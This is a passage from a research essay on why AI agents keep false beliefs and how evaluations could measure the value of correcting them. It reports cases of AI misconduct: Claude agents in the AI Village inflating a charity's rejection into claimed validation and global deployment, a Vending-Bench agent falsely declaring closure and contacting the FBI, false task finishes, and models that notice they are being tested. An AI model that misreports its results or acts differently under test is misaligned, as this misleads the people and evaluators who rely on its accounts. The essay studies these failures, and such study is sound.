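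Time costs should discourage belief inertia, because an agent that overlooks the knife wastes turns looking for it. Wang and colleagues' EVU method (estimate, verify, update) has the agent predict the result of its last action, compare the prediction with what it observed, and write an updated belief. EVU reduced the average number of turns per task from 20.4 to 18.2 and tokens from about 1,213 to 893, so an agent under a turn limit or a discount would gain from correcting these mistakes. Agents that made false finishes on long command-line tasks could also have gained from correcting them, since they still had time to raise their scores.

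These failures suggest that the short window isn't the sole cause, but it could still contribute indirectly. An agent trained on a mixed set of tasks may learn to ignore unexplained observations because they rarely affect its reward, and then ignore them even in tasks where they do. This explanation is less convincing for the ALFWorld agents trained by reinforcement learning. They were rewarded for completing the same kind of task in which they overlooked evidence, so their training should have discouraged the habit.

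Training experiments provide better evidence that windows and time penalties affect behaviour. TTI's rising step limit, LaMer's linked attempts and the discount in AppWorld all changed how agents worked. But none of these experiments tracked whether an agent gave up a particular false belief, so they show only that training can change behaviour that often leads to corrections.

### Limits of the model

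Ríos-García and colleagues argue that the failures come from the language model itself (the "base model") rather than the scaffold, the software that prompts the model and runs its tools. They measured each model's knowledge and reasoning with separate questions, then used the results to predict success on the tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%.

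In some trials, agents also received part of an earlier successful run. In tasks with a set procedure, one or two steps were enough to raise the success rate. In tasks such as identifying an unknown compound, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. Failures in these tasks were also persistent. Without help, the chance that an agent would succeed in all of four to six attempts fell below 5% in two of the fields.

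In these results, the language model mattered much more than which of the two scaffolds it used. But the scaffolds differed mainly in how the agent expressed its actions, so a more ambitious scaffold might matter more. The 41.4% also concerns task success, so it doesn't explain why agents ignored evidence.

The term "base model" can also mislead. In this study, it covers everything the developer trained into the model, possibly including reinforcement learning on short episodes, whereas it often means a model before any further training. The study didn't compare any model before and after such reinforcement learning. All three models reasoned in similar patterns, although they differed in ability. They could have learned those patterns from ordinary text or from later training that rewarded only final answers.

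Some failures seem to exist before reinforcement learning. The ALFWorld agents that had learned only from examples also showed belief inertia. But their training began from instruction-tuned models, whose developers may already have used reinforcement learning. Sobotka and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models without instruction tuning. Like the tuned versions, these models formed less accurate beliefs when the answer required more steps of inference. The researchers didn't test these models for shrinking updates, so it's unclear whether that failure comes from later training.

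Correcting a belief includes acting on the new one, and an agent may fail to do that even when the new belief is correct. In Sobotka and colleagues' matrix games, choosing the best action for the belief decoded from the model would have raised its expected payoff about 95% of the time. A longer window would reward acting on the belief, but these games already rewarded it immediately.

Training can reduce at least some of these weaknesses. When Wang and colleagues made EVU part of training, success rates rose by about 10 percentage points on average, and by about 3 when they only prompted for it. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO improved from 52.8% to 70.8% on unfamiliar tasks in ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks. The method changed how the agents handled evidence without extending the scored window.

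In ALFWorld, a prompted agent succeeded on 49.8% of tasks with EVU and on 46.3% when asked to reflect several times. Reflecting used more tokens, so the improvement with EVU didn't come simply from more thinking. Predicting a result gives the agent something specific to compare with what it sees. In the shop, an agent could predict that a flaky test would pass on some reruns, which would make a long series of failures harder to dismiss.

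### Long histories and repeated errors

An agent may also handle evidence badly because its history is long or full of mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues separated these two effects in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave a model a list that matched each word to a number, then gave it one word per turn and asked it to keep a running total of the numbers. They replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

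Even with an error-free history, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that length alone did some harm. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect under that condition, but they too made more mistakes when their history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to predict likely text tends to continue a series of errors with more errors. Similarly, a coding agent that has dismissed one failing test without checking might become more likely to dismiss the next.

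Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their developer had used reinforcement learning to train them to reason this way. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may have made the models aim for success instead of a likely continuation. Alternatively, earlier turns may have influenced the models less because the reasoning from those turns was no longer in their context. Removing the earlier history also helped models that didn't reason first, but asking them to verify their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

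If reinforcement learning on short episodes were the main cause of uncorrected errors, these reasoning models should have been more affected. But their success doesn't show that they could find and correct old mistakes. Their reasoning never referred to their earlier answers, so they may have succeeded by ignoring those answers. An agent in the shop can't ignore faulty order totals so easily, because the refund code has to use them.

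Context length can't explain all of the failures. The agent in ALFWorld overlooked the knife immediately after seeing it, and updates shrank in Sobotka and colleagues' games even though the prompts stayed short. Context length may still explain part of EVU's success, because the method replaces the full history with a short statement of the agent's current beliefs.

### Evidence that never reaches the agent

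Memory can preserve a false claim without the evidence that would correct it. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* warns that agents can pick up another agent's false claim, write it down and base decisions on it. In the shop's notes file, for example, the next agent reads that the test is "flaky" but sees no record of whether anyone checked.

Missing evidence explains part of the Gemini case. Gemini retracted its belief after running two tests that it had apparently never tried before, but it could have run them at any time. The agents in FeatureArc could also have run a failing test on the starting code before dismissing the failure, but they seldom did. Supplying evidence automatically would help in such cases, but it wouldn't explain why the agents didn't look for it.

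An agent can also keep a mistaken belief when it has evidence against it. Gemini claimed that an adversary was blocking the network, and when a successful search contradicted this, it interpreted the search to fit the claim. This resembles the belief traps that Zou and colleagues describe, in which a model interprets new answers in light of its earlier mistake.

Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes another case from the AI Village. Claude Opus 4.1 had built a tool that checked whether people qualified for benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. The only charity that replied, Heifer International, declined to use it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nevertheless told the other agents that the charity had "validated" the tool. Claude Opus 4.1 had itself received a rejection, and its notes, which were part of every prompt, contained both the rejection and the false claim.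 Over dozens of emails, Claude Opus 4.1 increasingly exaggerated the charity's support, eventually claiming that the charity was deploying the tool globally.

Opus had the contrary evidence in its context the whole time, so a lost memory of the rejection doesn't explain why the claim grew. The case is weaker evidence about mistaken beliefs, because an agent promoting a tool could exaggerate without believing the claim. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' reasoning, but they could have had one without stating it.

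### An experiment that would separate the causes

The clearest test would compare the same model before and after training and vary only the scored window. A developer could train copies of one model on pairs of linked tasks, such as the discount codes followed by the refunds. Every copy would do both tasks in the same repository, with the same turn limits and no penalty for time. The reward for the discount-code session would stop at submission for half of the copies and also include the refund score for the other half.

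The developer would then plant errors and count how many each copy corrected. The table uses invented numbers to show some possible results for errors that affect only the refunds.

| Before training | Trained with short window | Trained with long window | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 45% | The short window discourages corrections |
| 40% | 40% | 60% | The short window leaves the habit alone, but the long one encourages it |
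| 40% | 20% | 20% | Something else in training discourages corrections |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | The window makes no difference here |

If the long window made no difference, the developer could give the agents the contrary evidence directly or remove errors from their history. An improvement would suggest that the agents had lacked evidence or that earlier errors had misled them. If neither change helped, a limit of the model would become a more likely explanation. The long window could also make no difference because the refund agent ignores corrected notes, like the slot-machine players that never learned to use what they found, so the developer would need to check that corrections raised the refund score.

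The test should also include errors that affect the discount codes themselves. Agents in both groups would gain from correcting these before submission, so short episodes would not explain any that remained. Some tasks should start agents with correct beliefs that look doubtful, because an agent that drops every belief it questions would find many errors but also discard many correct beliefs.

To detect a difference between correction rates of 30% and 40% with 80% power, the developer would need about 350 independent attempts per group. The developer would also need several training runs for each window, since results can vary by several points between runs. This would be expensive for a large model, and only the developer of a closed model would normally have the version from before training.

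None of the studies described here makes this comparison on a large model, although such a study may exist. TTI comes closest, but it used a small model, varied the step limit instead of the scored window alone, and had no tasks whose benefits came after the episode ended. We can't tell how much of the behaviour in the AI-scientist and ALFWorld studies comes from short episodes until someone varies the scored window separately.

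## Evaluations that keep scoring after the correction

Even an evaluation with very long tasks can stop scoring as soon as the agent submits its work. To measure the later benefit of a correction, evaluators have to keep the agent's work in use and continue scoring after submission.

### A long task is not a long window

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, runs the model six times on each one, and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't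 mean that the agent works for two hours.

Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate was 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at roughly 16 hours according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

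METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that software can check. A long task can have a large *N*, the number of uses left before scoring stops, but METR never counts *M*, the number of uses after scoring stops. Suppose an agent relies on a belief once an hour. The careful check needs three later uses to raise the score, so it lowers the score in the last three hours of the task, whether the task lasts 4 hours or 16. Those three hours are 75% of the shorter task and 19% of the longer one, so long tasks reward more corrections. But the agent that adds discount codes never uses the order totals, and it wouldn't use them in a longer task of the same kind either.

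Critics of METR's measure mostly object that its tasks are unrealistic. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points to limits that METR itself lists, including automatic scoring and the small number of tasks that punish mistakes. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* notes that a software engineer may oversee projects that last months or years. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when it scores their work holistically instead of by algorithm. More realistic tasks would help, but scoring can still stop at submission, as it did in the 90-minute command-line tasks with false finishes.

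*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes three things that researchers often confuse: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can read at once, and whether information lasts between sessions. The length of the scored window is separate from all three.

### One long business run

Some evaluations cover a long period because they score a continuing business. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the cash. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, so months of lost sales from an early mistake can lower it.

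Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in 2025, with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while GPT-4o averaged $335. A person who played for five hours finished with $844. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent mistakenly believed its orders had arrived and tried to stock the machine with goods it didn't have. It then decided the business had failed, announced its closure, and tried to contact the FBI when its account was still being charged the daily fee.

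The agent had a tool that could check its stock in a few hours of simulated time at most. The long window made that check well worth the time, but the agent didn't recover. A long evaluation window can show how much an agent loses by not correcting a mistake, but it doesn't make the agent notice the mistake.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor, which lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs, which made both versions, estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a version where three models ran competing machines. Competition probably reduces what each machine can earn, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

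The successor counts only the agent's money on the last day. An agent that restocks just before the end therefore scores lower, even though a real business would need the stock the next morning. The original version also counted unsold stock at its wholesale price, which gave the agent some credit for value that would arrive later, much like the estimates that a trainer can add at a time limit.

Neither version shows how much a particular correction was worth, because the final balance depends on the agent's pricing, choice of suppliers and luck as well as its beliefs about deliveries.

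### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) scores software repeatedly as it grows. It has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and its own code from the previous checkpoint, but not the earlier conversation. One problem starts with a search tool for Python files and later requires the tool to handle other languages. An agent that built Python into every part of the program then has to rewrite much of it.

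Hidden tests cover the new features and repeat every test from earlier checkpoints. An error that the agent leaves at checkpoint 2 therefore lowers its score at every later checkpoint until the agent fixes it. The agent never sees the test results, so it has to find evidence of errors itself.

GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, passing all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. That rose to 28.1% when Orlanski and colleagues left out the tests from earlier checkpoints. So at 26 checkpoints, its new features worked but at least one earlier test failed. Some of those faults were probably there from the start, and the agent may have introduced others as it added features. The two pass rates don't distinguish between these cases. No model completed a whole problem, though the comparison doesn't include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.

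If the shop were a SlopCodeBench problem and the agent had written the code for order totals at an earlier checkpoint, fixing the rounding bug would raise its score at every later checkpoint. At the last checkpoint, fixing something the tests don't cover would again earn nothing.

### Findings, notes and rules that carry over

In other designs, the agent's knowledge carries over from one task to the next. *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemoryArena, which has 701 tasks in shopping, group travel, web research, and mathematics and physics, with an average of 6.9 linked parts per task. In a shopping task, an agent might buy a 75-inch television in one session and choose a stand in another. The agent has to remember what it bought, because a 70-inch stand fits the television but a 50-inch one doesn't.

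He and colleagues report low completion rates on MemoryArena, even for agents that do almost perfectly on older tests of recalling facts from long conversations. This is good evidence that remembering a fact and using it are different abilities. But MemoryArena mainly tests whether agents keep correct findings, so an agent could do well on it by never giving up anything it had written down.

*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) tests whether coding agents trust the right memories. In each sequence, earlier sessions contain a piece of evidence that the agent must use to complete the final session. For instance, a new fact about the code may have replaced an old one, or a reviewer's rule may apply to only one module. One kind of trap closely resembles the shop, because the agent has to remember that a test failure was flaky and had no real cause.

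Agents passed 21 of 180 final sessions without memory, 82 with a word-for-word record of earlier events, and 97 with a commercial memory service. Singh doesn't claim the service is better than the plain record, because that comparison was inconclusive. In an earlier round, the agents used outdated information in 20% of the checks for it and repeated an earlier error in 57% of the checks for repeated errors. Singh fixed in advance the sessions that supply the evidence, so the agents don't spend time finding it, and they have only one later session in which to benefit from it.

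*STALE* (2026) examines memories that a later observation makes false without mentioning them. A user might tell an assistant that they cycle to work, then say a month later that they have moved to another country. The assistant should stop relying on the old commute and anything it inferred from it, such as when the user gets home. Similarly, an agent in the shop that finds the rounding bug also has to question the refunds based on the faulty totals. *STALE* tests whether the assistant makes such revisions, not how much they are worth over a series of tasks.

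*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an agent benefits repeatedly from a corrected belief. The agent stores each belief about its environment as a rule that action *A* produces result *Y* under condition *C*. When a prediction fails, the agent writes down possible explanations and can use part of the current task's budget to run experiments that choose between them. The agent may act on a rule only after independent evidence from several episodes supports it, and must stop using it if later evidence contradicts it.

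On ALFWorld's household tasks, the method raised the success rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 42.5% to 66.4% and that of GPT-5.4 from 44.8% to 76.1%. The comparison agents had the same starting knowledge but couldn't act on learned rules. In a simulated reactor laboratory, agents with the method completed 83.3% of the normal tasks and 58.3% of the harder ones, while the comparison agents completed none. Agents also recovered when the experimenters changed the rules of a small grid world without telling them. These results cover the whole method, including what agents learned when they had no earlier belief to correct, so they don't measure the value of corrections alone.

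| Design | What carries over | What the score covers |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Money, stock and notes | Net worth at the end of the run |
| SlopCodeBench | The agent's own code | New and earlier features at every checkpoint |
| MemoryArena | Findings from earlier sessions | Linked tasks that need those findings |
| DreamBench-SWE | Evidence from fixed earlier sessions | One later session |
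| STALE | Memories that may be out of date | Whether the model revises them |
| EvoBelief | Rules that the agent has tested | Success on later tasks in the same environment |

### Finding and repairing one's own errors

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 11 ways of storing an agent's memory in *Harness the Memory*. In August 2026, they noted that their tests don't measure whether agents detect and repair their own earlier errors across sessions. Their review of 52 memory systems suggests that this gap is common, since two sets of questions about long conversations, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, accounted for 62% of the benchmark use they counted. Their own tests came closest to belief correction in questions where newer information contradicted older information, and the best combination of model and memory scored only 0.55 out of 1 on those.

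Several later benchmarks cover part of this gap. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) has 150 cases in which researchers plant faulty memories in shopping, travel and customer-support agents. The repair method starts with the faulty memories already identified, so the cases test repair but not whether the agent would have noticed a problem. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) follows 20 users over 500 sessions, with 2,185 points at which an assistant needs something from an earlier session. It tests whether the assistant keeps its knowledge current, not whether it finds its own mistakes.

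*StateWise* (2026) covers both diagnosis and repair. It compares agents on the same task with one memory record correct, false or missing. The outcome score was 80.7% with the correct record and 45.3% with the record missing, only modestly better than with the false one. An agent therefore gains little by deleting a false record if it doesn't find out what is true. Here too, the researchers planted the errors, and the score covers the task in which the agent uses the record.

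None of these benchmarks appears to let an agent make its own error, find it in a later session without a hint, and then do more scored work that depends on the repair. Combining two existing designs could do most of this. FeatureArc labels whether an agent missed, noticed or repaired its earlier errors, but each agent works in one continuous session. SlopCodeBench gives the agent a fresh session at every checkpoint but has no such labels. Adding FeatureArc's labels to SlopCodeBench would make it possible to count repairs across sessions without new tasks.

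### A planted-belief test

Counting repairs doesn't show how much they are worth. For that, a developer could plant a belief, let contrary evidence arrive at a known point, and keep scoring the work that depends on it. In the shop, the test could work like this:

1. The agent starts with a notes file that calls the order-total test flaky. In half of the sequences the note is false and the totals contain the rounding bug. In the other half the note is true and the totals are right.
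2. In the third task, the order-total test fails during a run that the agent has to make anyway. This failure looks the same in both halves. If the agent reruns the test, a real bug makes it fail every time, whereas the flaky test often passes.
3. The agent then does *k* further tasks in the same repository, such as refunds, invoices and a tax report. Each of them uses the order totals, and hidden tests score each one.

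The sequences with a true note penalize false corrections. An agent that wrongly decides the test has found a bug may change totals that were already right, and the refunds then fail.

The next table shows the results the developer would expect, using the earlier example's values for the careful check and for the loss from a wrong belief. The hasty agent drops the belief at the first failure without checking it. All figures are relative to an agent that always keeps the belief, and the average again assumes that 30% of such notes are false.

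| Further tasks (*k*) | Careful, note false | Careful, note true | Careful, average | Hasty, note false | Hasty, note true | Hasty, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.08 | −0.11 | −0.05 | +0.20 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| 3 | +0.44 | −0.13 | +0.04 | +0.60 | −0.60 | −0.24 |
| 10 | +1.70 | −0.20 | +0.37 | +2.00 | −2.00 | −0.80 |

If the test used only false notes, the hasty agent would look better at every value of *k*. The true notes show that its habit does more harm the longer the work continues. *KEEPER* (2026) uses a similar principle to test agents that repeatedly rewrite their own memory. It measures both how long errors last and how many valid facts survive, because an agent could remove every error by forgetting everything.

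Plotting the score against *k* separates two quantities that a single score combines. What the agent gives up by being careful, *c*, sets where the line for its average score starts, and the gain, *g*, is the slope of that line. A curve plotted from real scores would also show whether the loss from an error grows or levels off as the work continues, which the formula leaves out.

Half of the notes in the test are false, so if the developer averaged all the sequences equally, the careful agent would seem to break even after about 1.2 tasks instead of 2.1. The developer should instead weight the sequences with false notes by the share of such notes that are wrong in the agent's ordinary work, which would have to be estimated from real projects.

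Comparing agents that revise their beliefs with those that don't would also be misleading, because an agent that notices the bug is probably better at writing refunds too. The developer can avoid this by saving everything just before the failure and running three copies from that point. The first copy sees the failure and decides for itself what to do. The developer corrects the note for the second copy. The third never sees the failure. The difference in score between the second and third copies is the value of having the right belief, and the first copy's score shows how much of that value the agent obtains by itself.

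Agents may treat a planted note differently from one of their own, so a more natural way to plant the belief would be to let the agent guess early on and save the guess. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) suggests that this would work. When personal assistants stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, they recorded 86–100% of them as confirmed facts. A guess that the test is flaky could easily be recorded as fact in the same way.

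The score for each task should come from the finished work, but the developer also needs a record of what the agent believed. Under a useful rule from *PACMI* (2026), an answer counts as reusing an outdated memory only if it treats the memory as current, so an agent that writes "we used to think this test was flaky" hasn't made an error. The developer should also check for remaining copies of an error, such as a false claim left in a code comment after the agent corrects its notes file. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a wrong memory can shape an attempt that the agent then stores, so that "stored descendants" of the error remain available later.

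The agent shouldn't know how many tasks remain, because it could then check only when it expected more scored work. A developer who wants to measure that tendency could tell a random half of the agents that scoring ends with the current task. If those agents investigate the failure less often than the others, they have learned to treat the end of the scored window as a reason not to check. This comparison would also help separate the effect of the scored window from other causes of uncorrected beliefs.

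### Expense and noise

Long sequences are expensive, but most developers can afford them for coding tasks of this size. GPT-5.5 cost $1.51 per checkpoint on SlopCodeBench, so a sequence of 13 similar tasks would cost about $20, and 100 sequences about $2,000. Claude Opus 4.6 would cost about twice as much. The real cost would be somewhat higher, because the cost per checkpoint more than doubled over the course of a problem as the code grew. METR's evaluations already involve about 1,000 runs per model and take at least one to two weeks.

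Noise is a harder problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run on Vending-Bench ended at $476, far below its average, and five runs are too few for a precise comparison. The number of sequences that each group needs depends on how much scores vary and whether tasks in the same sequence tend to go well or badly together. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, it is about

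$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2\,[1+(k-1)\rho]}{k\,d^2}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of a task's score, ρ is the correlation between two tasks in the same sequence, and *d* is the difference that the right belief makes to each task's score. With σ = 0.4 and *d* = 0.2, an evaluation with one further task needs about 63 sequences per group. With ten further tasks, it would need about 7 if the tasks were independent. But one badly organised file can spoil all ten, which makes their scores correlated, and with ρ = 0.5 the number rises to about 35.

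Those 35 sequences contain 350 tasks after the evidence, compared with 63 for the short version. A developer who only wants to know whether the right belief helps should therefore run many short sequences, but finding the shape of the curve requires long ones. Starting the copies from the same saved state helps in both cases because it removes differences that arose before the evidence.

### Memory loss and stubbornness

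An agent that acts on the old belief in the seventh task may never have revised it, or may have revised it and then lost the correction. The score does not distinguish these failures, but they need different remedies.

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, developed a way to separate them. They tested 10 memory systems and 6 models in more than 400 runs, each lasting 50 to 200 sessions. At intervals they asked each agent questions about earlier sessions under three conditions. In the first, the agent used its own memory as usual. In the second, the researchers gave it the relevant entries from its memory. In the third, they gave it the relevant parts of the original history.

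If the agent answers correctly only when given the right entries, it had stored the fact but failed to retrieve it. If it needs the original history, the memory system lost or distorted the fact when writing it. If it still fails with the history, memory isn't the main problem. Zhu and colleagues caution that these comparisons indicate the likely stage of failure but don't prove the cause. They also ask about facts that never changed, which shows whether an agent has trouble with updates in particular or forgets things in general.

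In the shop, the developer could pause before the seventh task and show a copy of the agent the earlier failure and the results of any reruns. If the copy now accepts that there is a bug, the agent had probably lost the evidence. If it still calls the test flaky after seeing a long series of identical failures, it is holding on to the belief. Zhu and colleagues found some failures of this second type. Models often couldn't keep track of values that depended on many updates, even with the full history in their context.

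### Agents that recognise the test

An agent that suspects a test may check more carefully than it would in ordinary work. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that models in the competitive version of Vending-Bench knew they were in a simulation, but it gives few details. A notes file with one suspicious claim, followed by a failure that contradicts it, could look like a deliberate test.

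The true notes offer some protection when an agent guesses that it is in a planted-belief test. The agent still doesn't know whether its note is false, so it can't score well by dropping every doubtful belief. It has to investigate, which is the ability the developer wants to measure. However, the test may then show only that the agent can investigate, and may overstate how often it does so outside tests.

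To reduce this risk, the developer could use real repositories with known bugs, let the agent form the belief itself, vary the type of belief, and include many sequences without a contradiction. The best check is to compare the results with ordinary use. If agents investigate 60% of suspicious failures in the test but only 10% of similar failures in real projects, they are either recognising the test or responding to some other difference. FeatureArc found that agents checked few of the failures they dismissed, which shows that a developer can count such behaviour from ordinary records.

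### Predicting later results from early ones

A developer who can't run every sequence to the end could predict the later results from the early ones. Economists face the same problem with programmes whose effects take years to appear. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several short-term outcomes into one prediction of the long-term outcome.

The method uses two sets of data. In older data, researchers have both the short-term outcomes *S* and the long-term outcome *Y*, and they estimate the average long-term outcome for each set of short-term ones:

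$$h(s) = E[\,Y \mid S = s\,]$$

In the new experiment, some people receive the treatment (*W* = 1) and others don't (*W* = 0), but only the short-term outcomes are available. The researchers calculate *h*(*S*) for each person and compare the two groups:

$$\text{estimated long-term effect} = E[\,h(S) \mid W=1\,] - E[\,h(S) \mid W=0\,]$$

Athey and colleagues tried this on a job-training experiment in California. They found that employment in the first six quarters could have predicted the programme's effect on average employment over nine years. The prediction's standard error was 35% smaller than the direct estimate's, because the index leaves out later variation unrelated to the programme.

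For agents, *Y* might be the total score over ten further tasks, and the treatment might be a change to the reward that encourages careful checks. The developer would run some sequences to the end, use them to learn how early measures predict later scores, and stop the other sequences early. RLHS also judges later effects without waiting for them, but it relies on simulating those effects, whereas the surrogate index needs records of completed sequences.

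The method assumes that the treatment (*W*) affects the long-term outcome (*Y*) only through the short-term outcomes in the index (*S*). More precisely, *Y* must be independent of *W* once *S* is known. A later version of *The Surrogate Index*'s abstract calls this the Prentice surrogacy assumption.

This assumption fails in the shop if the index contains only the result of the discount-code tests. A careful check doesn't change whether those tests pass, so the index predicts no later effect, while the true effect over ten further tasks is +0.47. If the index also included the number of turns, and weaker agents had taken more turns in the older data, the turns spent on a check would make it predict worse later results.

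The developer can fix the index by adding a measure that the correction does change, such as a hidden test of the order totals at submission. The careful check reduces the chance that the belief about the totals is wrong from 30% to 6.5%, and a wrong belief leads to a loss of 2.0 over ten further tasks. The predicted effect is then 0.235 × 2.0, or +0.47, which is correct. But the developer has to have thought of the order totals beforehand, because the index misses the value of correcting any belief that none of its measures reflect.

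The older data must also resemble the new experiment. A new model might get the totals right but leave misleading notes for the next session, and an index based on older models would miss the harm. Training agents to raise the index would make this problem worse, since they could learn to score well on its measures without improving the later work.

Athey and colleagues show how to estimate the bias when an assumption fails and how to test the assumptions against outcomes that arrive later. A developer could run such a test by continuing a random tenth of the sequences to the end and comparing their scores with the predictions. In the job-training example, the index was a shorter record of employment, which was also the outcome the researchers wanted to predict. For agents, the closest equivalent would be the scores on the first two or three tasks that use the corrected belief, so even a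 shortened evaluation would have to continue briefly after the correction.
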